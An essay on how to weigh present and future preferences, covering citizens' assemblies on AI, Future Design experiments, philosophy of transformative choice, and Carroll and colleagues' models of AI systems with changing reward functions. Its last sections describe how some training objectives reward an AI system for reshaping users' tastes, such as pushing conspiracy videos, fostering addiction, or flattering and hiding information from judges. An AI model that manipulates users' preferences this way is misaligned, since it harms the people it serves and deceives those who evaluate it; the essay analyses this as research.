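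In Snohomish County, the proposal most closely related to work was that the county should use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace a whole department. It got 79% of the vote, short of the 80% that proposals needed to pass. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) counts 29 members, not 40, perhaps because some left. If all 29 voted, one more vote would have been enough for it to pass. One member who described herself as "very against AI" said that the county could not feasibly keep every employee while also paying for a system that did their jobs. She was talking about a budget, and might have answered quite differently if money had been no obstacle.

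Some members' views of AI did change. A woman who arrived in Snohomish hoping to stop everything came to see that AI could help with services like translation. In Switzerland, the 39 members who filled in a final questionnaire had, on average, become more favourable to AI. They may have learned something or got used to the subject. The main expert speaker also worked for the centre that organised the event, although members rated its neutrality highly.

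A control group can show that discussion changed people's answers, but not that the new answers are better forecasts. To test that, researchers would have to compare the forecasts with people's views after a change has happened. For example, they could convene an assembly before a city introduces a road charge, then check whether members predicted their own views three years later more accurately than similar residents who did not take part predicted theirs. If not, the assembly may have taught members about traffic without helping them predict their future tastes.

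### An assembly on the pace of AI

*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) argued for involving randomly chosen citizens. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a global assembly on how fast companies should develop the most advanced models. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for a slower pace in September 2026, but neither the American nor the Chinese government wants to be the first to slow down.

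Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt, where hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Suppose a country gains 10 if both countries slow down, 4 if it races, and nothing if it slows down alone. It should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to do the same. Anything that makes each side more confident that the other will slow down can therefore end the race without force.

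Landemore and Tang think that confidence requires both someone to verify what companies are doing and a witness whom every side believes. Companies have promised to let in outside evaluators, but evaluators whom the companies engage and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds will not reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang think an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments could be that witness.

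The argument depends on the payoffs. If a country expects to gain 12 by racing while its rival slows down, it will race even if it trusts its rival completely. President Trump seems to see the situation this way. He rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). An assembly might still put political pressure on him, since in five polls between 55% and 77% of Americans said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. But it wouldn't provide the reassurance that Landemore and Tang describe.

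Another objection is that assemblies are suited to only some tasks. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, thinks they are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to reviewing later whether institutions acted properly. They are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical failure, which takes speed, expertise and sometimes secret information. In an emergency, officials would act within limits that an assembly had set beforehand. On this view, an assembly could decide what level of danger should halt development, but specialists would have to judge whether a particular model had reached it.

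Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, accepts that there may not be enough time for assemblies in every country, and proposes three stages. AI systems would first consult hundreds of millions of their users and draft principles within months. People would then correct the draft in online discussions. If time allowed, national assemblies leading to a global one would replace the draft. Meta's 2022 online forum on bullying in virtual reality, which involved nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries, suggests that the second stage is feasible. Landemore concedes that a draft based on chatbot users' views would have limited legitimacy, but replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations built on them.

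People need less foresight to judge how fast society should change than to judge what it should become. The driver may have no idea whether she would like a post-work society in her tenth year of living in one, but she could still vote for a pace that lets a few regions try it first.

### Speaking for a future generation

Future Design, a method from the Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo, has people judge from a different position rather than giving them more information. Some participants speak for people who will live decades from now.

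Kamijo, Komiya, Mifune and Saijo (2017) tested the idea in *Negotiating with the future*. Groups of three chose between two sums of money, and taking the larger sum left less for later groups. Groups in which one member was assigned to speak for the later groups chose the smaller sum 60% of the time, compared with 28% for the other groups.

The result shows that a spokesperson can make people more considerate, but the game doesn't test whether she knows what later people will want. Every player wants money, and that doesn't change from one group to the next, so projection bias can't lead her to a wrong prediction. Part of the effect may also come from the instructions, since someone asked to speak for later groups can guess what the experimenter hopes she will say.

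The town of Yahaba, in northern Japan, used the method for real planning. Some residents discussed the town's future as themselves, while others imagined they were living there in 2060. The two groups then negotiated. *Reconciling intergenerational conflicts with imaginary future generations* (Hara, Saijo and colleagues, 2019) reports that more than half of the measures the groups agreed on came from the imaginary residents of 2060.

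Those residents still had the tastes of the 2010s. If the driver speaks for a woman of 2060 who has never had a job, the driver may give that woman her own longing for the depot, or invent tastes that she thinks suit the future. Either way, her answer could differ from her usual one without being more accurate, and nobody can check until 2060.

A quicker check is possible where a change has already happened elsewhere. Researchers could ask people in a city without a road charge to speak as residents who have lived with one for five years, then compare their answers with those of people in a similar city that has had one for five years. Collecting ordinary forecasts from the first city as well would show whether speaking as a future resident makes people's predictions more accurate.

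### Remembering adaptation and asking people who know

People can also draw on changes they have already been through. In *Disability and Sunshine* (2005), Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson asked healthy people to recall an upsetting event from at least six months earlier and say whether their feelings about it had grown stronger or weaker since, then to consider how their feelings about a disability might change over time. Exercises of this kind sometimes brought healthy people's estimates closer to patients' own.

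An exercise that reminds people how well they cope may raise all their forecasts, even those that aren't too low. It would probably have made the forecasts of Germans who stayed unemployed for five years less accurate, because those were, if anything, already too hopeful.

To find out whether the exercise improves people's judgment or just cheers them up, researchers would have to test it both on changes that people tend to get used to and on changes that they don't. If it improves judgment, it should raise people's forecasts of how happy they would be after being widowed, and leave their forecasts about long unemployment roughly where they are. Until someone shows this, a pollster who uses the exercise before asking about a post-work society would be pushing people towards "yes" without knowing whether their answers should change. The pollster could make the exercise fairer by also asking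 people to recall something they never got used to.

Gilbert, Killingsworth, Eyre and Wilson (2009) tested testimony more directly in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice*. They asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute date with a man. Some women saw his photograph and profile, while others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. The women then went on the date and rated it. Predictions based on the other woman's rating were off by about half as much as those based on the photograph and profile, although most women thought the profile would be more useful.

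This is an improvement in accuracy, because the researchers compared each woman's prediction with what she later reported. However, the second woman met the same man a few minutes after the first, whereas the driver would have to rely on retired colleagues or people on long unpaid leave, who don't work but live in a society where others do.

The organisers of an assembly would also have to decide which witnesses to invite. In the German data on retirement, about as many people became less satisfied as became more satisfied, so a single pensioner's honest account could give members the wrong impression. It would be safer to choose witnesses by lottery, as members are, and to show members how answers varied across a large sample.

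### Conversations with an older self

Software can now simulate someone who has lived through a possible future. Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, asked 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 to name two options they were torn between, such as medical school and law school. The software aged each person's photograph by 30 years and copied their voice. A language model then generated memories for an older self who had taken one of the options, and participants talked to this older self for at least seven minutes. A control group only thought the decision over.

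| Older selves in the conversations | Change in decision | Share who made it | Share in control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A only | Switched to A | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| Option B only | Switched to B | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| A and B | Switched to either | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| A, B and a new option from the software | Chose a new option | 20.0% | 2.7% |

People who met one older self tended to move towards the life it described, although chance could explain the differences in the top two rows. The model derived the new option from a participant's goals. Someone torn between medicine and engineering who loved teaching might meet herself as a professor of bioengineering. Eight of 40 people chose a new option, compared with one of 37 in the control group. But nobody suggested a new option to the control group, so a line of text with the same idea might have worked as well as the talking portrait.

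The conversations did not make participants feel significantly closer to their future selves than thinking alone did. Those who changed their decision were also less determined to follow through.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues present the older selves as aids to imagination, not predictions. Their experiment measured only what people decided that day, so it cannot show whether anyone chose a life they will like better. Researchers could learn more by studying a change that many people go through within a year, such as moving to a new city. Some participants would talk to a version of themselves from one year ahead, while others would think alone. A year later, researchers would compare how closely each group's forecasts matched their own reports.

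### Who writes the future

The software presented every choice as one that had turned out well. A participant could meet herself as a contented doctor or lawyer, but not as someone who had left medical school in debt. If a pollster used it to ask about a post-work society, the driver might meet a version of herself who sings in a choir and sees her grandchildren every day. A different instruction would produce one who sleeps until noon and has not left the flat for days. Both futures are possible, and the software would present either one in her own voice.

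The writer may also steer readers unintentionally. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 leading AI models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found some models more secular or more individualist than any of those societies. Such a model might write a future for a devout woman in which she focuses on personal fulfillment and is no longer interested in her parish.

Low-tech exercises carry the same risk. On the second weekend in Snohomish County, members acted out a scene in which someone having a heart attack calls the emergency line and reaches an AI operator that does not recognize how serious the call is. They then wrote recommendations based on the experience. If the facilitators had written a scene in which every human operator was busy and an AI answered at once, members might have written different recommendations. The scene was probably not the only influence,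 because some members had worried about AI replacing operators since the first weekend.

Organisers can measure how much a script steers people by writing two versions and assigning them at random. Suppose people who meet a happy older self rate a post-work society 7 out of 10 on average, and those who meet an unhappy one rate it 3. Their answers then depend heavily on the script, and neither average is a good guide to what people would come to think. Averages of 5.2 and 4.8 would be more reassuring, but both scripts could still contain the same mistake. For example, both writers might assume that a woman who has never had a job would measure her life by the career she missed.

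## Which self's preferences should count

Suppose researchers could forecast the bus driver's tastes perfectly. She rates a post-work society 3 out of 10 today, and they tell her she would rate it 7 after living in one for ten years. If she then says no, projection bias is not the reason. She still has to decide how much that future rating should count in a choice she makes with her present tastes, and philosophers who have studied such choices disagree about this.

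### Choices that change the person choosing

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it changes both what a person knows and what she values. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the change in knowledge with durian, a fruit whose taste nobody can imagine without trying it. Eating durian doesn't change a person's values, but having a child may change both her knowledge and her values.

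The main example in *The Transformative Experience* (Paul, 2014) is a one-time chance to become a vampire who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends and relatives have already become vampires, and they say it is wonderful. Their enthusiasm is hard to use in making your decision because it reflects vampire tastes, which you don't have when you choose.

Decision theorists usually advise people to give each outcome a utility, weight it by its probability and pick the option with the highest total. Paul argues that this advice fails for transformative choices, such as whether to become a vampire. If you cannot imagine being a vampire, you cannot work out its utility that way. Even if someone told you the utility you would assign as a vampire, you would still have to decide whether to use that or the one you assign now.

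Testimony may help with the first difficulty. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, denies that parenthood is impossible to imagine, and argues that even if it were, a woman could choose rationally by relying on what others tell her about its value. She also considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses, because they are glad their children exist and may mistake that gladness for evidence that they chose well.

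Statistics may help too. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person's future utilities as something else she is uncertain about. If 60 of 100 people like the driver came to rate a life without work at 8 and the other 40 at 2, the driver could expect a rating of 5.6 without being able to imagine either outcome. The philosopher Sarah Moss objects that people should act on knowledge, which they cannot get from sparse figures about others. Pettigrew agrees that they can't, but thinks people can use statistics carefully enough to justify a choice without knowing how it will turn out.

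Paul worries instead that someone who picks a life based on other people's scores is not choosing authentically. This seems less serious for the driver than for the would-be vampire, because the driver has had weekends and holidays and can imagine part of a life without work. Her harder problem is that the 7 would come from a woman who values different things.

### Desires that are past or still to come

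Parfit (1984) asked whether a desire that someone has lost can still give them a reason to act. Between the ages of 7 and 24, he wanted above all to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. The desire then faded, although he never came to think that poetry mattered less. He expected most people to find it hard to believe that his old desire still gave him a reason to write poems.

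If a desire can stop counting because it is past, it is unclear why a future desire should count before anyone has it. Parfit used this argument against the theory that a rational person gives equal weight to all her present and future desires. Perhaps the driver longed at 19 never to have a job. Anyone who tells her to count the 7 because she will one day give that rating herself has to explain why she may ignore what she wanted at 19.

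People want some things only if they will still want them when the time comes. For example, a person who wants to swim when the moon rises usually wants to do so only if she still feels like it then. The driver's fondness for coffee at the depot may be like this, and if so, she loses nothing important when it fades. Her wish not to become someone who is content with games and long breakfasts is different, because it is about her later self and doesn't depend on what that self would want.

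It is harder to decide how much a future self's desires should count when they rest on value judgments. Parfit discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values sex, spontaneity and frequent risks, and believes that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. Parfit thinks that if the young man finds those later values contemptible, it would be irrational for him to give them the same weight as his current ones.

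The exception is if he expects to grow wiser. He should then trust his later judgment, but he has in effect already changed his mind. People can also grow less wise. Parfit mentions poets who make worse choices in each new edition of their selected poems.

So it matters why the driver's rating would rise from 3 to 7. She might discover that her neighbours respect her just as much without a job, in which case her later self knows something she doesn't. Or she might stop caring about supporting herself. By her present values that would be a loss, and telling her she won't mind it later gives her no reason to accept it.

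Present values should not always take priority, however. Someone who does not care today about next year's toothache still has a reason to see a dentist. In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Shemmer accepts that future reasons sometimes have authority over present decisions, though less often than Parfit thought. The driver could likewise reject her later view of self-reliance and still consider her later backache.

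### Being glad afterwards

A person who expects to approve of a choice later often takes that as a reason to make it. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) gives the seemingly sensible example of deciding that she should work on her paper this evening instead of going to the cinema because she will be glad tomorrow that she did.

She then imagines a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a child. The girl knows that she would love the child and be glad that she had him, but she should still wait until she is older. Her later gladness would be reasonable, and she would not have to deceive herself to feel it. She could admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited, without wishing that her son had never been born.

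Harman concludes that a preference can be reasonable later without being reasonable now, even if the person learns nothing in between. Beliefs are always supposed to be true, so someone who knows what she will reasonably believe next year may have grounds to believe it already. But which preferences are reasonable depends partly on whom a person loves, and the girl does not yet have a son to love.

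Gladness about a choice is therefore evidence for it only when the person is glad because the choice was better. Harman lists several things that undermine this evidence, including misleading information, attachment to particular people, and an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Stronger gladness is not better evidence. Harman describes Mary, who is barely coping with four children and knows that a fifth would leave the whole family worse off. If Mary had a fifth child, she would be far more glad of it than she would ever be of having decided against one.

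Suppose the driver meets her husband in a choir that she joins once her afternoons are free. She would be glad that the jobs had gone, but this would be little evidence that the society was better. It would be real evidence if she were glad because her back had stopped hurting. Researchers who ask people after a change whether they approve of it should therefore also ask why.

Her case may be closest to another of Harman's examples, in which a man considers joining the army reserves. He now likes his laziness and his habit of challenging authority, but military life would make him tough and obedient, and he would come to value both traits. Harman thinks the man's future approval is not a good reason to enlist. Many people find this verdict less obvious than the one about the girl, since nobody would be worse off if he joined.

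Pettigrew also thinks it is a mistake to reason from future gladness, but for a different reason. He imagines a cafeteria with two menus. The first gives you a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then serves you the sorbet. The second gives you a pill that makes you hate both, though the ice cream slightly less, and then serves you the ice cream. You will wish for something else after the first menu and be relieved at your choice after the second, yet the first is obviously the better dinner.

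On this view, each life should be judged by how much a person would like it with the tastes she would have in it. After ten years without work, the driver might rate the post-work society at 7 and a society with jobs at 4. After ten more years of driving, she might rate the society with jobs at 8 and the post-work society at 3. She would be glad of her choice either way. Pettigrew would compare the 7 with the 8, which slightly favours keeping the jobs if only her later selves count.

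### Weighting past, present and future selves

Pettigrew does not think that only later selves count. He had spent more than ten years trying to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that fatherhood might change what he valued. He proposes that we treat a person as a group whose members are her past, present and future selves, with the present self as its chief executive. The present self relies on her own beliefs about the facts, but when it comes to values she takes a weighted average:

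value of an option = a × past utility + b × present utility + c × future utility

The weights a, b and c lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If an option has several possible outcomes, she calculates this average for each outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability and adds the results.

Suppose the driver's past and present selves rate a post-work society at 3, and her future self would rate it at 7. All three would rate a society that keeps jobs at 5. If the weights on the three selves sum to 1 and c is the weight on her future self, the post-work society is worth 3 + 4c, so it is the better choice when c is above 0.5.

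| Weight on future self (c) | Post-work society | Society with jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 6.2 | 5 |

In Pettigrew's example, Aneri must choose between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. She would rate conservation at 6 throughout her life. She rates police work at 2 now but would rate it at 18 later, because police training tends to make people value conformity more. She should therefore join the police if her future self gets more than a quarter of the weight.

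All these numbers have to be on the same scale. If the driver starts rating more generously, as widowed people in the German panel may have done, the decision may not change. Pettigrew discusses several ways to compare different selves' utilities, but they require more information than two ratings out of 10.

Pettigrew thinks that rationality alone does little to determine how much weight each self should get. He instead offers considerations based on Parfit's idea that we have reason to care more about the selves to whom we are more closely connected. Selves are connected partly by shared memories and beliefs, which usually weaken over time, so a person may give less weight to a self forty years away than to one five years away.

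Past sacrifices may also matter. In Pettigrew's example, Blandine practised music for years and studied hard at school so that she could support herself as a musician, but two weeks ago she lost interest in music and now wants to study physics. She earned her university place through that earlier work. Pettigrew thinks she may give some weight to what her past selves worked for, just as a young woman may go to university partly because her late grandmother gave up painting and walking to teach her.

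People may also give more weight to selves who share their present values. Pettigrew reaches this point by asking what would happen if every self counted equally. Suppose you can either get used to an oppressive society or reform it a little. Your past and present selves rate the oppressive society at 2, but your future self, once used to it, would rate it at 9. All your selves would rate the reformed society at 4. With equal weights, the oppressive society averages about 4.3, so you should get used to it. Pettigrew finds such advice monstrous, and he avoids it by giving less weight to selves with very different values.

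The more a way of life would change someone, the less say this remedy gives to the person who would actually live it. It also treats a self who has learned something and a self whom circumstances have worn down the same, if their values are equally far from the present ones. Parfit's distinction between growing wiser and growing less wise would help, but someone has to judge which is happening.

Age also matters, because young people have more future selves. Suppose each future year counts one-twentieth as much as the driver's present self, her past doesn't count, and she would reach her rating of 7 quickly. If she is 30 and expects 40 more years, her future selves together get two-thirds of the weight, and the post-work society wins by 5.7 to 5. If she is 60 and expects 15 more years, they get 43% of the weight, and it loses by 4.7 to 5. Two drivers with identical tastes and perfect forecasts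 could therefore vote differently without either making a mistake.

### Contentment that adapts to what is available

The main reason to distrust later contentment is that people often learn to want what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster asked why anyone should judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants if the society has shaped those wants. He called a preference adaptive when a person unconsciously adjusts it to the options she has, and distinguished this from a deliberate effort to like one's life.

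The economist Amartya Sen cited a survey in Bengal in 1944, the year after a great famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health. Sen took this to mean that the women had learned to expect little, and argued that we should not measure deprivation by complaints. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, an Indian woman who carried bricks for most of her life while men moved on to better-paid work, and who accepted this as the way things were.

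People in a post-work society might become content in the same way. If a few owners controlled the machines and nobody could change that, people might stop minding, because people tend to rationalise what they cannot change. Their high ratings would then result from their powerlessness and would not show that it was harmless.

Satisfying people's wants would be even less impressive if the society had created those wants. Parfit imagines a drug that gives no pleasure but makes you wake each morning with a strong desire for another dose, which is always available. You would satisfy a strong desire every day and be no better off. He therefore prefers to count what people want for their lives as a whole. By that standard, the driver's rating of 7 for the whole society is better evidence than a record of how often she got the entertainment she craved.

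One reply is that present preferences are adaptive too. The driver left school knowing that she would have to earn a living, and the people around her respected those who did. She may have learned to take pride in work and to see idleness as shameful because she had to work, in which case her 3 is as suspect as her 7.

Calling a preference adaptive can also beg the question. Harman notes that the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes rejects the claim that deaf people who are glad to be deaf are merely making the best of a bad situation. A critic who makes that claim has to assume that being deaf is worse. Likewise, someone who dismisses contentment without work as adaptive may be assuming that a life with work is better, which is the point at issue.

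Approval of a change is better evidence when people can still go back, as Stockholm's voters could. Approval of how things are now is also better evidence when people have an alternative, so the driver's attachment to work would be less suspect if she had been able to live comfortably without it.

Nussbaum's solution is to assess what people are able to do and be, rather than what they prefer. Her list includes bodily health, friendship, play and control over one's surroundings. A researcher could check whether people in a post-work society were healthy, had friends and could vote out whoever controlled their income, however content they said they were. But Nussbaum's list also includes the right to seek employment on equal terms with others. Including it makes sense while people without jobs are often poor and dependent, but it might not belong on the list if that were no longer true.

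### When a public chooses

So far the driver has been choosing for herself. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) asks whether it is wrong to cause someone else to have a transformative experience, or to try to prevent it. A government that decides for or against a post-work society would cause or prevent such an experience for millions of people.

Even unanimous support may hide disagreement. Pettigrew imagines two friends, Maura and Noni, deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which is either a biography of the president or a political drama. Maura would rate the biography at 3 and the drama at −5, and Noni would do the reverse. Each is 75% confident that it is the film she would like, so each expects a rating of 1, higher than the 0 she gives to staying at home. They agree to go, but whichever film it is, their average rating will be −1. Voters could similarly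 choose a post-work society if half expected a quiet life of family and worship and the other half expected to escape from both.

An average also doesn't show whether the people who suffer are the ones who benefit. If the driver has five miserable years and then twenty good ones, the later years may make up for the earlier ones, but if she dies after the fifth, her neighbour's good years don't compensate her. Parfit complicates this contrast by imagining adults who must decide whether to impose a hardship on a child, either for his own benefit as an adult or for his younger brother's. Most people see possible unfairness only if the brother benefits. Parfit replies that a child has so few psychological connections with his adult self that the hardship might be unfair in both cases. If he is right, a government cannot justify hardship now just by promising that the same people will be happy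 later.

Children and people not yet born have no settled view of work to override. Whether they grow up with or without jobs, they will probably be glad of it. Harman's argument suggests that their gladness in either case should not decide which society to choose. Different couples would also meet in each society, so after a few generations the two would contain different people, each with reason to be glad of the choice that led to their existence.

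We could instead give future people's preferences some weight, as Pettigrew does with those of future selves. But there may be so many future people that they outweigh everyone alive today, and a government could then satisfy more preferences by raising children who are easily pleased. It seems safer to ask what would be good for future people whatever tastes they acquire, such as health, education and the power to change the arrangements they inherit.

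Later approval is also a poor substitute for consent. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that governments may nudge people, meaning steer them without forcing them, if this makes them better off by their own judgment. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses a problem that Paul and Sunstein found with this test. People may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. Pettigrew looks for a replacement in his weighted average, which also counts the values people had before the nudge.

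But some people would welcome such a change. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to care about it a little less, and expects that spending time with a more frivolous friend would help. A pollster could ask the driver whether she would come to like a life without work, and also whether she would want to become someone who liked it. If she said yes to the second question, a government that changed her tastes would at least have her agreement beforehand.

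A public that said no might try to bind its successors. Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit estates and fears that he will lose his ideals. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. When he does ask in middle age, she may feel that only the young man she married could release her from the promise. A country could similarly write a duty to preserve jobs into its constitution or into the goals of its AI systems, though this would bind later generations who never agreed to it, as well as the people who made the choice.

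There may never be a single moment to ask for consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* points out that love can transform people through steps such as a smile, a coffee and a dinner, none of which is transformative alone. Paid work could disappear in a similar way, through slightly shorter weeks and slightly larger payments. Even if a country voted before every step, earlier votes would shape the tastes behind later ones, as in Karnofsky's world of repeated choices.

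## How AI systems should weigh present and future preferences

Voters who shorten the working week step by step change their own later tastes without planning to. An AI system could change its users' tastes too, and its training may reward it for doing so. Suppose a company trains an assistant to keep the bus driver as satisfied as possible over the next ten years. The assistant can succeed by giving her more of what she likes or by getting her to like something that is easier to supply.

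Weighing present and future preferences is harder when an AI system can influence the future ones. When parenthood changes a person, nobody has chosen her new preferences for being easy to satisfy, so Pettigrew's weighted average of past, present and future selves can take the future self as given. An AI system that used the same average would have some control over what the future self prefers, so giving any weight to her ratings would also reward the system for making her easy to please.

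*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse if she ever requests unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that and order fast food. If its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then eat badly and feel truly satisfied, an outcome that might have horrified her at the start.

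AI systems can already change what people think, though not always for the worse. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite an experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. They also cite one in which short conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. Most of us would welcome the second change, so a rule against all influence would prevent some good.

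### A model with changing tastes

AI researchers often describe a system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, its circumstances change, and it receives a reward. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most total reward. A fixed formula sets the reward, which amounts to assuming that the user's tastes never change.

Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed formula with a separate formula for each "cognitive state" a person could be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects her ratings, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods, and the system's actions can change it. They call this model a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. In it, the driver rates a free Tuesday one way with today's tastes, and would rate it differently with the tastes she would have after ten years without a job.

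If one policy is best by every set of tastes a person could come to have, the system should follow it. Otherwise, the model alone does not determine which policy to follow, and the designers have to choose an objective that specifies whose ratings count at each step.

### Eight objectives and one choice

Suppose an AI system must choose either a society with jobs or a post-work society for all of the next ten periods, and that everyone is alike. With their present tastes, people rate each period of the jobs society at 6 and each period of post-work life at 3. After one period of post-work life, their tastes change, and they rate the jobs society at 2 and post-work life at 8.

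Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and the table applies each to this choice. Three of them depend on what would happen if the system did nothing, so the table has separate columns for a world where jobs would continue anyway and a world where they would disappear anyway.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Choice if inaction keeps jobs | Choice if inaction ends jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
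| Initial reward | The sum of all periods, rated with the tastes people start with | Jobs, 60 to 30 | Jobs, 60 to 30 |
| Real-time reward | The sum of all periods, each rated with the tastes people have at the time | Post-work, 75 to 60 | Post-work, 75 to 60 |
| Final reward | The sum of all periods, rated with the tastes people end up with | Post-work, 80 to 60 | Post-work, 80 to 60 |
| Myopic reward | The current period only, rated with current tastes | Jobs, 6 to 3 | Jobs, 6 to 3 |
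| Privileged reward | The sum of all periods, rated with the one set of tastes that designers consider correct | Jobs by present tastes (60 to 30), post-work by adapted tastes (80 to 20) | The same |
| Natural shifts reward | The sum of all periods, each rated with the tastes people would have had by then if the system had done nothing | Jobs, 60 to 30 | Post-work, 75 to 24 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave tastes to develop as they would have without the system | Jobs, the only option allowed | Post-work, the only option allowed |
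| ParetoUD | No sum: a policy that no reachable self rates below inaction, and that no alternative of this kind improves on for one self without costing another | Jobs | Post-work |

Real-time reward is appealing because the person living through a moment seems the best judge of it. In the example, post-work life scores 3 in the first period and 8 in each of the other nine, for a total of 75. But the objective can also reward a system for changing people against their will. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who would rate his first conspiracy video at −100, but watching it would make him a believer who rates every later one at 100. A system that plans more than two steps ahead does best by always showing him conspiracy videos. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to this objective, because a click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

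Real-time reward also requires predicting how people will rate a life they have not tried. If the system relies on people's own forecasts, projection bias affects its decision. With an α of 0.4, close to the figures for snacks and mugs, people who will come to rate post-work life at 8 predict only a 6. The total for post-work life then falls from 75 to 57, and the system keeps jobs. Any α above one third has this effect. Two systems with the same objective could therefore make opposite choices about work if only one relied on these forecasts.

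The case for final reward is that people often judge better in hindsight, but this objective ignores the views of anyone the system has not yet changed. In the example, final reward favours post-work life by 8 to 6 even over a single period, whereas real-time reward favours it only when there are at least three. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people choose between finished answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. A model can do well in such training by flattering its judges or hiding information from them.

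Under initial reward, a system gains nothing directly by changing people's tastes, since their later ratings do not count. But it may keep people as they were, an effect Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If a man endorses his unhealthy habits of thought when he begins therapy with a chatbot, one that serves his initial preferences would encourage those habits, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

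A system that optimizes initial reward can also make a person miserable. In a case adapted from Parfit's poet, Derek longs to write poetry but would hate being a poet. The system would push him into that life and keep him there, because only his original ambition counts.

A myopic system ignores the future, so it has no incentive to change people for later gain. It can still influence them harmfully when doing so brings an immediate reward, as when a misleading headline gets a click but leaves the reader disillusioned later. YouTube experimented with systems that planned further ahead, partly to avoid such clickbait, but Carroll and colleagues point out that longer planning can make slower strategies worthwhile, such as getting users addicted. A myopic system would also be poor at tasks that take patience, such as teaching someone a language.

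The natural shifts reward objective uses the standards people would have developed without the system. This lets standards change over time, but people drift into bad habits on their own, and the objective treats those habits as authoritative. It also doesn't prevent the system from influencing people. Derek would have kept his ambition if the system had left him alone, so the system still pushes him into poetry.

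Constrained real-time reward does prevent influence, but it allows the system to do very little. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, the system's best policy is to do nothing.

ParetoUD (Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability) allows a system to change people if none of the selves they could become would rate the result below inaction. A treatment for the driver's back pain might change her outlook on life and still pass, if she would approve of it with either outlook. But a single objecting self blocks a policy. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that because inaction always passes this test, the rule would often lead a system to do nothing.

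These three cautious objectives give opposite answers in the last two columns of the table, although people's tastes are the same in both. Suppose one company runs the system and its rivals are about to automate every job anyway. Jobs would then end without the system, so a government that asked the company to protect them would be asking it to interfere with how people's tastes would otherwise develop. Whoever defines inaction therefore decides the outcome, and it is hard to say what would happen without AI in a world that AI is already transforming. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction can be hard to define, and recommend particular caution where it is.

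The remaining option is privileged reward, which works well if the designers pick the right set of tastes. In the example, they have two candidate sets and no way to choose between them.

### The same numbers with an addictive entertainment

Now suppose the system offers an endless stream of games and shows instead of a post-work society. People who have never tried this entertainment rate ordinary life at 6 and a life spent on the entertainment at 3. After one period of it, they rate ordinary life at 2 and the life spent on entertainment at 8.

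Every total in the table stays the same, so real-time reward favours the entertainment by 75 to 60, just as it favoured post-work life. Many people would call the change in preferences capture in the entertainment case, and might call it welcome adaptation in the post-work case. But an objective that depends only on the ratings and how they change must treat the two cases alike, so it will be wrong about at least one of them.

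Carroll and colleagues make this argument by comparing Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. She does not want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. After it nudges her, she has more energy and is glad of the nudges, even those she gets when tired. Her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, yet many people would favor Diana's later preferences and Bob's earlier ones.

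One objection is that the model leaves out whatever makes the cases different. For instance, the driver might learn something true about herself from post-work life, while the entertainment only gives her a craving. Carroll and colleagues agree that more information would help, but they doubt that designers could list everything relevant in advance for a system that millions of people use for many purposes.

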